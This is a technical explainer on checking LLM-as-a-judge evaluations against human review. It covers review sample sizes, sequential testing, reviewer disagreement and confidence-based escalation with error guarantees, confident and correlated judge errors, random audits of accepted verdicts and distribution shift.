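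Teams often compare a judge with experts on a handful of items, decide the agreement is good enough, and discard the human ratings. Kim proposes keeping human ratings as the target and using the judge to reduce how many the team needs. The judge rates all N items, and people rate n of them, chosen at random. The team uses the judge's ratings to predict the human rating of every item, then corrects the average prediction with the actual human ratings, much as in PPI++. Because the team controls which items people review, the estimate is valid in large samples even if the predictions are poor.

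Let n* be the number of reviews that the team would need without a judge, and let R be the correlation between the predictions and the human ratings. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives:

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

Without an LLM judge, a team needs 200 human reviews to estimate a pass rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points either way.

| Items the judge rates | Reviews needed, correlation 0.3 | Reviews needed, correlation 0.8 |
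|---|---|---|
| 400 | 191 | 106 |
| 2,000 | 184 | 77 |
| Unlimited | 182 | 72 |

With 2,000 items and a correlation of 0.3, the calculation is 2,000 × 0.91 / (10 − 0.09), or 184 reviews. This weak judge saves only 16 reviews, compared with 123 for the strong one. Rating more items with the judge soon stops helping, because the number of reviews can't fall below n*(1 − R²). The largest possible saving is therefore a fraction R² of the reviews, so a judge with a correlation of 0.5 can save at most a quarter of them.

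As Kim concludes, a judge can be useful without agreeing closely with people. But with a correlation of 0.3, it would save $80 at $5 a review, which might not cover the cost of setting it up.

If the judge does worse on some kinds of item, people can review more of those. In Kim's example, R² is 0.8 in one group of 500 items and 0.3 in another. Matching the precision of 200 reviews takes 94 reviews with the best split, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. It takes about 101 if people review the same share of both groups, and 195 with a bad split of 150 in the first group and 45 in the second. Reviewing an equal share is therefore a safe choice unless the team has good evidence about where the judge is weak.

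The main danger is overestimating R from a small pilot. A correlation of 0.8 measured on 30 items has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.90. If the team plans for 0.8 and collects 77 reviews, but the true correlation is 0.6, the result will be only as precise as 118 reviews without a judge, and the margin of error will be 9 points instead of 7. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value of R. At 0.62, the bottom of that interval, the team would need 129 reviews.

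The formula is for estimating an average. It doesn't give the number of outputs people must read to find a rare failure. It also assumes that each item gets one human rating and that the raters' judgments are a sound standard.

### Reviewing in stages

A team can avoid paying for more reviews than it needs by buying them in stages. It can use the first 30 to 50 to test the instructions, measure how often reviewers agree and get a rough value of R. If the team then changes the instructions, it should leave those early labels out of the final result.

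Testing the results after each stage raises the chance of declaring a false winner, because each test is another opportunity for random variation to produce a significant result. An ordinary significance test, run once, has a 5% chance of declaring a winner between two equally good models. With tests after 100, 200 and 300 reviews, the chance that at least one declares a false winner is about 11%.

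The O'Brien–Fleming method, which statisticians developed for clinical trials, keeps the overall chance of a false positive at about 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at early checks. The table shows how many comparisons one model must win, assuming no ties.

| Reviews so far | Ordinary test at every look | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 68 |
| 200 | 114 | 118 |
| 300 | 167 | 168 |

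With these three looks, the corrected rule is to stop when one model is at least 36 wins ahead. If people prefer the better model on 60% of prompts, the team will need about 230 reviews on average instead of 300. In exchange, a model needs only one more win at the final look than it would have needed without the early looks.

A team can also stop reviewing early when the challenger is unlikely to win. If B has 90 wins after 200 reviews, it would need 78 of the last 100 to reach 168. Stopping there and keeping A saves $500 and doesn't raise the chance of a false winner.

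Before the review starts, the team has to decide how many times it will check the results and when. The prompts reviewed at each stage must be a random sample. If people review the hardest prompts first, the team could stop on a result that holds only for hard prompts. To check after every review, the team needs a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval that stays valid however often the team checks.

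### What official guidance asks for

NIST released the first public draft of its guidelines for automated benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), on January 30, 2026. The draft describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary, and NIST invited comments until March 31. In early December, NIST's list of announcements showed no final version. The agency's newest evaluation draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers the extra ability that people gain from using AI and is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

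The AI 800-2 draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test and reporting results. According to Princeton's comment, the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on the best or worst case. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in their study of 14 models, want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NFHA asked NIST to recommend human review alongside automated scoring in high-stakes areas such as housing, lending and healthcare.

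The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK, the European Union and Japan, completed its own guidance in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, calls it the group's first. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is more specific about judges. It asks evaluators to:

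- compare the judge with human judgments on a representative sample, and consider adding periodic human review
- start with a small trial and human or automated spot checks
- consider several judges or rubrics, and methods such as prediction-powered inference
- use a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of test items
- keep the judge's full logs and record model versions and settings.

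The document also warns that a provider's configuration changes can be hard to detect from overall results, which is a good reason to keep a fixed set of labelled answers. It advises reading transcripts, especially those of failed runs, which reveal answers that the judge wrongly failed. People also have to read passes to find the answers it wrongly passed.

Neither the Network's document nor NIST's announcement says how many human labels are enough or how much agreement a judge needs, and the Network treats interpreting results as out of scope. A team that follows the Network's guidance in full therefore still has to decide for itself when a result is too uncertain to act on.

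### Reviewers who disagree

People also disagree with each other, and how much depends heavily on the task. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters decided whether an AI's response broke a given rule. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students rated replies to health misinformation. The table compares these studies with two described earlier. The measures differ, so the figures are comparable only within each row.

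| Study | Measure | Between people | Between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari | Correlation | 0.967 | 0.275 and 0.340 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Agreement rate | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| *Ask or Answer* | Scott's pi (corrected for chance) | 0.63–0.78 | 0.55 |
| *Agreement Is Not Quality* | Shared labels | 0.52 | 0.30 |

In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. But there were only 90 comparisons between people, which is too few to tell whether the judge was slightly worse or slightly better than a person.

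The choice of human standard can change the result more than the choice of judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. Before collecting labels, a team should decide whether "correct" means agreeing with at least one expert or with the majority.

Comparing a judge with the average of many people can make the judge look better than it is. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) found that a judge's scores correlated better with the average of 16 experts' scores than the experts' scores did with each other. But an average is less noisy than one person's scores, so almost any reasonable rater will match it better. If experts' scores correlate at 0.3 with each other, one expert's scores will correlate at about 0.51 with the average of the other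 15. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.45 with the average would exceed 0.3 but still do worse than a typical expert.

Adding reviewers per item can reduce random disagreement, but it can't make up for choosing the wrong reviewers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The LLM judge was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters.

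| | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater | 0.45–0.90 | 0.48–0.50 |
| Reliability of the panel's average | 0.71–0.96 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Judge's correlation with the panel's average | 0.43–0.61 | 0.03–0.07 |

The expert and crowdworker panels were both reliable, but the judge looked much more useful when compared with the experts. By Kim's formula, it could save at most 19% to 37% of the expert reviews, depending on which quality was rated, and less than 1% of the crowd reviews. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

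Narayanan found a reason to prefer the experts for comparing models, but doesn't claim that they were right. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings and about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the source article. A team can run the same check on its pilot. If reviewers' ratings hardly differ between models that are clearly unequal, more ratings from those reviewers won't help the team choose.

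The experts' reliability may also be partly due to the procedure. They rated the summaries twice and could see each other's first scores before the second round. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41, which was below the crowdworkers' 0.49, to 0.71. The experts may have corrected real mistakes or moved towards each other's opinions, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

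### Reviewers who see the judge's verdict

Asking people to approve or correct a judge's verdicts can lead them to copy those verdicts. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using a preregistered experiment in which 410 people marked the themes in quotes from community conversations, producing more than 7,000 annotations. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

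People who saw suggestions often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. They also reported more confidence in their work, but they were no faster. In the main dataset, they took 66 to 91 seconds per quote, compared with 54 without suggestions, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. When Schroeder and colleagues graded the models against the assisted labels, the scores rose significantly.

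These labels were subjective, with several defensible answers, so the effect may be smaller when an answer is plainly right or wrong, but it probably doesn't disappear. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites experiments in which people followed a model's assessment even when it was demonstrably wrong, and warns that tired reviewers start to agree passively.

The effect matters most when the reviewers' labels are meant to measure the judge's errors. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of items and reviewers who see its verdicts catch only half of those mistakes. The judge will appear to be wrong on 10%, and any correction that uses those labels will be too small.

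When reviewers must see the judge's verdicts, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests planting some wrong ones to test the reviewers' attention. A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%.

### Blind labels and a rule for disputes

A better solution is to hide the judge's verdict and collect two independent labels. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of AI systems that refine scientific hypotheses, two experts received the same instructions as the judge and saw neither its labels nor each other's. An error counted only if both experts flagged it.

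That rule avoids false alarms but misses more real errors. The table compares it with three alternatives, assuming that each reviewer independently catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers.

| Rule | Failures caught | Good answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 5% |
| Both reviewers must flag it | 81% | 0.25% |
| Either reviewer can flag it | 99% | 9.75% |
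| A third reviewer settles disputes | 97% | 0.7% |

Having a third reviewer settle disagreements between the first two gives the best balance and adds little work to a two-person review. If 10% of the answers are failures, the first two reviewers will disagree on about 31 of 300 items. The review will then take about 631 labels, compared with 300 for a single reviewer. At $5 per label, that raises the cost from $1,500 to about $3,155. If a missed failure could cause serious harm, it is safer to count an answer as a failure when either reviewer flags it. None of these rules corrects a misunderstanding that all the reviewers share.

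When a team wants to estimate an average or compare two models, labeling a new prompt usually adds more information than labeling an old one again. The team can then give a second label to only about 60 randomly chosen items, to measure how well the reviewers agree. When a single label could block or permit a release, every item should get a second label.

A workable procedure is:

1. Write down what counts as a failure or a win, with examples, and choose reviewers who know the subject or resemble the intended users.
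2. Hide the judge's verdict, the models' names and the other reviewers' labels, and randomise the order of the answers.
3. Save both independent labels before anyone discusses them.
4. Send disputes to a third reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier labels. If the dispute is about specialist knowledge, involve an expert, as *Ask or Answer* did for its largest disagreements.
5. Mark the items that remain in dispute as unresolved, and check whether they could change the decision.

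Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that a single correct label may not exist when the criteria are ambiguous or people disagree on principle. The team can often choose between models without one. For example, reviewers might prefer model A on 160 prompts and model B on 120, with 20 unresolved. Even if B gets all 20, A still leads by 160 to 140. If the count were 145 to 135, the unresolved prompts could reverse the result, and the team would have to decide which of the conflicting standards it wants the product to meet.

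## Sending uncertain verdicts to human reviewers

Once a team has decided that human review is worth its cost, it has to choose which items people will see. It can accept the verdicts that are probably right and pass the others to a person or a stronger judge. This is escalation, and the share of verdicts that the team accepts without it is the coverage. The procedure has five steps:

1. Get a confidence for each verdict, a number that should be higher when the verdict is more likely to be right.
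2. Draw a random sample of the items and have people label them without seeing the verdicts. This is the calibration set.
3. For each possible threshold, count the calibration items whose confidence reaches it and the wrong verdicts among them.
4. Choose the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate, allowing for chance.
5. Accept new verdicts that reach the threshold and escalate the rest.

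Sending uncertain verdicts to human reviewers works only if wrong verdicts tend to have low confidence. Suppose a judge makes 100 errors in 1,000 verdicts, and people review the 300 least confident. If 80 of the errors are among those 300, the 700 verdicts accepted without review include 20 errors, or 2.9%. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the reviewers find about 30 errors, and about 10% of the accepted verdicts are still wrong.

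### Sources of confidence

| Source | How to get it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the judge for a number from 0 to 100 | Often too high, and bunched on a few round numbers |
| Token probability | Read the probability the model gave to its verdict | Often too high, and some providers don't supply it |
| Agreement across runs | Judge each item several times, with the same or varied prompts | Costs more, and a judge that repeats a mistake looks certain |

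*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced this procedure for LLM judges, with a guarantee about the accepted verdicts. It also introduced Simulated Annotators, a new way to estimate the judge's confidence. The judge compares the same two answers up to five times. Each prompt includes up to five example comparisons labeled by one person, and that person changes between runs, so each run imitates a different annotator. The method averages each answer's probability across the runs. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence. If five runs give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.62.

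The table compares the three sources on pairs of answers from AlpacaEval. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of verdicts that are right. AUROC is the chance that a correct verdict has a higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Source | GPT-4 Turbo: calibration error | GPT-4 Turbo: AUROC | Mistral 7B: calibration error | Mistral 7B: AUROC |
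|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.414 | 0.490 |
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.374 | 0.457 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.075 | 0.632 |

AUROC matters more than calibration for escalation because it measures how well confidence ranks correct verdicts above incorrect ones. If every confidence is 15 points too high, raising the threshold by 15 points sends the same verdicts to reviewers. No threshold can make up for a poor ranking, and Mistral 7B's own probabilities ranked its verdicts slightly worse than chance.

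Imitating particular people may contribute little to the improvement. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error was 0.113 and its AUROC 0.705, close to its results with real labels. On a summarisation dataset, random labels also improved calibration but barely changed AUROC, so real labels did help there. On Chatbot Arena, five runs gave a coverage of 63.2%. A single run with labelled examples gave 60.9% at less than a quarter of the cost, so a team can reasonably start with a single labelled run.

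These judges are old, and the best source of confidence scores may have changed since. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, notes that Anthropic has never supplied token probabilities for Claude, that Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. Hsiao improved the judges' stated confidence by warning them that they had been overconfident and telling them to argue for both verdicts before deciding. Calibration error fell for all ten models in the main test; for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it fell from 9.1% to 3.3%. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points for the five newer models and fell by an average of 1.8 points for the five older ones.

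Hsiao also compared the two sources, stated confidence and token probabilities, on four GPT models. On subjective tasks, stated confidence performed better for the two newest models. But the study measured calibration and correlation with human ratings, not whether low confidence identifies wrong verdicts. A team should check that on its own calibration set before relying on either source.

### Testing a threshold

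Suppose a team will tolerate errors in at most 10% of accepted verdicts. At a threshold of 0.85, the judge's verdicts on 200 calibration items qualify, and 16 of them are wrong. That is 8%, but the true error rate could still be above 10% if the sample contained unusually few errors by chance.

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound allows for this. It is the true error rate at which a sample of this size would have a 5% chance of containing so few errors. For 16 errors in 200 accepted items, the bound is about 12%, which is above the 10% limit, so the threshold fails. The team could allow at most 12 errors in a sample of that size. If the error rate stayed at 8%, the team would need about 650 accepted items to bring the bound below 10%.

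| Threshold | Accepted, out of 300 | Errors | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 7 | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 11.9% |

Jung and colleagues test thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest down, and stop at the first one that fails. In this example, the team would use a threshold of 0.90 and accept half of the verdicts instead of two-thirds.

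The fixed order prevents a team from trying many thresholds and keeping one that passed by luck. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) search many combinations of thresholds in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. Their stricter variant corrects for this by dividing the 5% by the number of combinations. With 20 candidate thresholds, the same correction raises the bound for 7 errors in 150 from 8.6% to 11.7%, so the 0.90 threshold fails too.

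A very strict threshold can fail just because so few items reach it. Even with no errors, it takes 29 accepted items to bring the bound below 10%. The team should therefore start at a threshold that accepts more than 29 items, and choose it from the confidences before looking at the human labels.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee sets a target rate of agreement with people and a chance of failure, which Jung and colleagues set at 10%. With at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration set, people will therefore agree with at least the target share of accepted verdicts.

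This is an average over accepted verdicts, so it doesn't apply to any single verdict or to each type of item separately, and it doesn't cover the items that the team escalates. "People" means the majority of the annotators, or one person where the data has only one label per item. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, comparing judges with a pooled label, such as a majority vote, often makes the judges appear to match or surpass people.

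In the best-known result, Jung and colleagues used Mistral 7B to judge comparisons from Chatbot Arena, passed uncertain cases to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4 Turbo, and left those that were still uncertain undecided. The system decided 79.1% of the comparisons and agreed with people on over 80% of those. Out of 1,000 comparisons, it would decide 791, up to 158 of which could differ from the human choice, and leave 209 for people.

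GPT-4 Turbo alone agreed with people on about 78% of all comparisons, so the gain in agreement was small. The cost saving was larger because the two cheaper models made 88.1% of the accepted verdicts.

A higher target shows more clearly what the threshold test adds. The table gives the results for 85% agreement over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
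|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, accept everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, accept any confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold chosen without an upper bound | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, tested thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Treating a confidence of 0.85 as an 85% chance of being right almost never worked. Choosing the threshold from the calibration error rate alone worked about half the time, as expected when an estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

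The escalated items were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on them, compared with 90.2% on the accepted items. A single human label is therefore less reliable on the items sent to reviewers, which is a good reason to collect two independent labels and resolve disagreements.

### Choosing among more than two answers

Jung and colleagues' guarantee applies to comparisons of two answers. When a judge chooses among many, as in best-of-n selection, it divides its probability among all of them, and higher confidence may no longer mean a better verdict.

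In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one had lower agreement with people. This share would be 0 for an ideal confidence score and about 0.5 for a random one. For Qwen2.5 72B on summaries, it rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with 20. For Llama 3 8B on Chatbot Arena, it reached 0.46.

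Their repair has two stages:

1. **Make a shortlist.** On the calibration set, record where the judge ranked each answer that people preferred. With 99 calibration prompts and a 10% limit on misses, sort these ranks and take the 90th. If it is 3, shortlist the judge's top three answers for every new prompt. The shortlist will include the human choice at least 90% of the time.
2. **Choose from it.** Use the gap between the scores of the judge's choice and its closest rival as the confidence, and test thresholds as before. Escalate the prompt if the gap is too small.

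Let α be the limit on how often the shortlist misses the human choice, and ε the limit on wrong choices from a shortlist that contains it. Agreement among accepted items is then at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), or 85.5% with limits of 5% and 10%. This combined guarantee also assumes that a stricter threshold never makes the shortlist more likely to have missed the human choice. The assumption roughly held in the experiments, but a team would have to check it on its own data.

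With the shortlist, the share of misordered thresholds stayed at 0.08 or less. Li, Zhou and colleagues also report that their method accepted more items and met its targets more often than the single-stage method. The gain in coverage is easier to explain than the gain in meeting targets. When confidence ranks verdicts badly, a fixed-order test remains valid because it stops at the first failure, but it often stops early and accepts few items. With few accepted test items, the measured agreement can also miss its target by chance.

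### Adding a reasoning model before people

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to divide labelling work among a cheap model, a slower reasoning model and people. The cheap model labels items with low uncertainty, the reasoning model labels those in the middle, and people label the rest. The method uses a calibration set to estimate the error rate for every pair of thresholds, adds a margin for chance, and picks the cheapest pair that stays within the error limit.

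On MATH-500, with two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this approach cut the cost by 78.51% compared with having experts label everything, and kept the error rate below 5%. The saving depends on the prices of the two models and the experts. The models were solving maths problems rather than judging answers, so the result is only a rough guide to what a judged evaluation would save. In this study, token probabilities were a more reliable measure of uncertainty than stated confidence, though Hsiao advises the opposite for larger and newer models.

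The error limit in *HyPAC* covers all items, including those that people label, and counts the human labels as correct. If models label 600 of 1,000 items and people label the other 400, a 5% limit allows 50 errors, all among the models' 600, so the models' error rate could reach 8.3%. Jung and colleagues' limit would apply only to those 600. A team that will act on individual accepted verdicts needs this stricter limit.

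### Confident errors

A threshold can't catch wrong verdicts that have high confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such verdicts are for JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The paper compared JEV with 16 other judges on benchmarks including RewardBench, which consists mostly of ordinary preference and safety comparisons, and the harder JudgeBench.

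The researchers are at Carnegie Mellon University. They acknowledge funding from NIST and a centre at their university, and API credits from OpenAI, which makes several of the other judges. They report no ties to TypeSafe AI.

The table treats a confidence of 0.9 or more as high. Each judge saw each pair once.

| Judge | Error rate at high confidence, RewardBench | Error rate at high confidence, JudgeBench | Share of all errors with high confidence, RewardBench | Share of all errors with high confidence, JudgeBench |
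|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 2.1% | 6.5% | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5% | 2.0% | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 53% | 68% |

Escalating every verdict with confidence below 0.9 would send most of JEV's errors to human review. The same threshold would leave about 30 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44 errors on JudgeBench unreviewed, although Gemini is the more accurate judge overall. JEV does better here partly because it is seldom confident. Only 138 of its 350 JudgeBench verdicts reached 0.9, so reviewers would have to check the other 61%.

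JEV's confidence was less useful when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. With its probabilities averaged over both answer orders, JEV's error rate at high confidence was 7.9% on such pairs and 1.5% on pairs where the right answer was more elaborate. On general chatbot replies with no reference text, JEV agreed with human labels of whether a reply contained invented content only 53.5% of the time, which is close to guessing, yet its average confidence was 0.91. Its right and wrong verdicts had similar confidences, so no confidence threshold would help. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were about as inaccurate on these replies and even more confident.

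Some apparent errors by a confident judge are mistakes in the human labels. When a researcher re-labelled the disputed items in a sample of 240 factual answers, JEV's errors fell from 30 to 10 and GPT-6 Astra's from 32 to 4. Before tightening a threshold, a team should recheck the calibration items where a confident judge disagrees with the human label.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A stronger or different judge can correct a confident error only if it receives the item and doesn't make the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) expected JEV and ordinary LLM judges to fail on different items, because JEV gives a verdict immediately and the others reason first. They compared the judges on 5,003 judgments about essays, dialogues, chatbot replies and other texts. They declare no incentives from TypeSafe AI or from Perplexity, whose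 similar model they also tested.

Three cheaper LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, judged the 12 items on which JEV was most confidently wrong in each of seven datasets with graded scales. Of their 252 verdicts on these 84 items, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. If the judges' errors were independent, about 50.3% would have done so. For Perplexity's model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

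Some of these items have no clear right answer. JEV made 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, and 62 of them were on items the raters disagreed about. The judges may share a reasonable reading that differs from the majority's, but a team that wants its results to match people's ratings still has the same problem.

Passing uncertain cases from JEV to one of these LLM judges therefore improved accuracy only slightly. Even when the researchers used the correct labels to choose ideal thresholds, the combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. It still helped cut costs.

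Li, Miao and colleagues had better results with a stronger second judge. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. In a live test on 570 new pairs, JEV alone was 76.1% accurate, and passing its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra raised this to 90.2%, the same as GPT-6 Astra alone. The team had to escalate 74% of the pairs and saved about a quarter of the cost. The difference between the two studies probably comes from the tasks as well as the judges, because a stronger model can check whether a calculation is right but can't work out an unwritten convention that human raters followed.

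Shared errors also limit panels of judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes the panel worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. By this formula, an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

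All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, or 5.1% of all items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. If a team accepted only this panel's unanimous verdicts, up to 51 of 341, or 15%, could be wrong.

Repeated runs of a single judge are usually even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges on LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have.

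New evidence may help an uncertain judge when another opinion doesn't. In Badshah and colleagues' method, an uncertain judge searches the web and grades the answer again, and the case goes to a person only if the judge is still uncertain. On four sets of factual questions, this gave much higher coverage than either step alone at the same target error rate. The method suits errors caused by missing knowledge rather than questions of taste, which a search won't settle.

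### Random checks of accepted verdicts

When several judges are confident and wrong together, neither a confidence threshold nor a panel will reveal the error. People also have to review a random sample of the accepted verdicts. Labels on escalated items can't replace this check because they cover only items on which the judge was unsure.

Suppose a team accepts 8,000 of a judge's 10,000 verdicts and people label the other 2,000 answers. The judge passes 90% of the accepted answers and people pass 60% of the escalated ones, so the overall pass rate is 84%. Reviewers then check 200 random accepted verdicts and find nine answers that the judge wrongly passed and one that it wrongly failed. The error rate is 5%, with an upper bound of 8.3%, so the threshold still meets a 10% limit. But because most of the errors are wrong passes, they inflate the pass rate among accepted answers by about 4 points.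 The corrected overall pass rate is about 81%.

A team comparing two models should check the accepted verdicts on both, because the judge's errors can favour one model even when the error rate is within the limit.

Regular checks can also show when a judge is getting worse. If 5% of accepted verdicts are normally wrong, a team that checks 200 at a time can investigate whenever it finds 17 or more errors. This is the same alarm level as for the 200 re-graded answers described earlier. If the true error rate doubles to 10%, each check has about a 79% chance of raising the alarm.

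### When the data changes

The guarantee assumes that the calibration set and the new items are random draws from the same source. If the mix of items changes, the error rate can exceed the limit even if the judge stays the same. Suppose 4% of accepted verdicts on customer questions are wrong, and 20% of those on calculations. If accepted items include nine customer questions for every calculation, the overall error rate is 5.6%. If half the accepted items are later calculations, the rate rises to 12%, and a threshold that used to meet a 10% limit no longer does.

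Jung and colleagues tested whether thresholds set using answers from some of the models in Chatbot Arena would work on answers from others. The system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. This is encouraging for teams that judge new models, but the prompts all came from the same site, so the test doesn't show what happens when the task changes.

Li, Miao and colleagues used 96 pairs to choose a threshold that would keep the combined system within 2 points of GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy. On new pairs, the system did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on RewardBench but 4.8 points worse on JudgeBench. The threshold failed because too few of the calibration pairs, only 32, came from JudgeBench.

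They also simulated ways to avoid this with GPT-6 Astra as the second judge. Thresholds that just met the 2-point limit on the labelled sample broke it on other pairs in 40% to 50% of simulations. Using a lower confidence bound to allow for chance cut this to about 5% with 96 labels, and setting a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it to 0.6%.

Even a change in the answer format can move a verdict across a confidence threshold. When Li, Miao and colleagues put the same question to JEV as a choice between two labels and as a yes/no question, the probabilities differed by 0.055 on average. A verdict with a confidence of 0.92 in one format could easily fall below a threshold of 0.9 in the other.

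A team should therefore test its threshold again whenever it changes the judge, the prompt, the answer format or the kind of task. A sudden change in coverage is a warning sign that the team can detect without human labels. If the judge normally escalates 20% of items and this rises to 35%, the new items probably differ from the calibration set. Stable coverage is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a judge can be just as confident on unfamiliar items. Until a new threshold passes testing, the old guarantee doesn't apply, and people should review any verdict that could decide the outcome.
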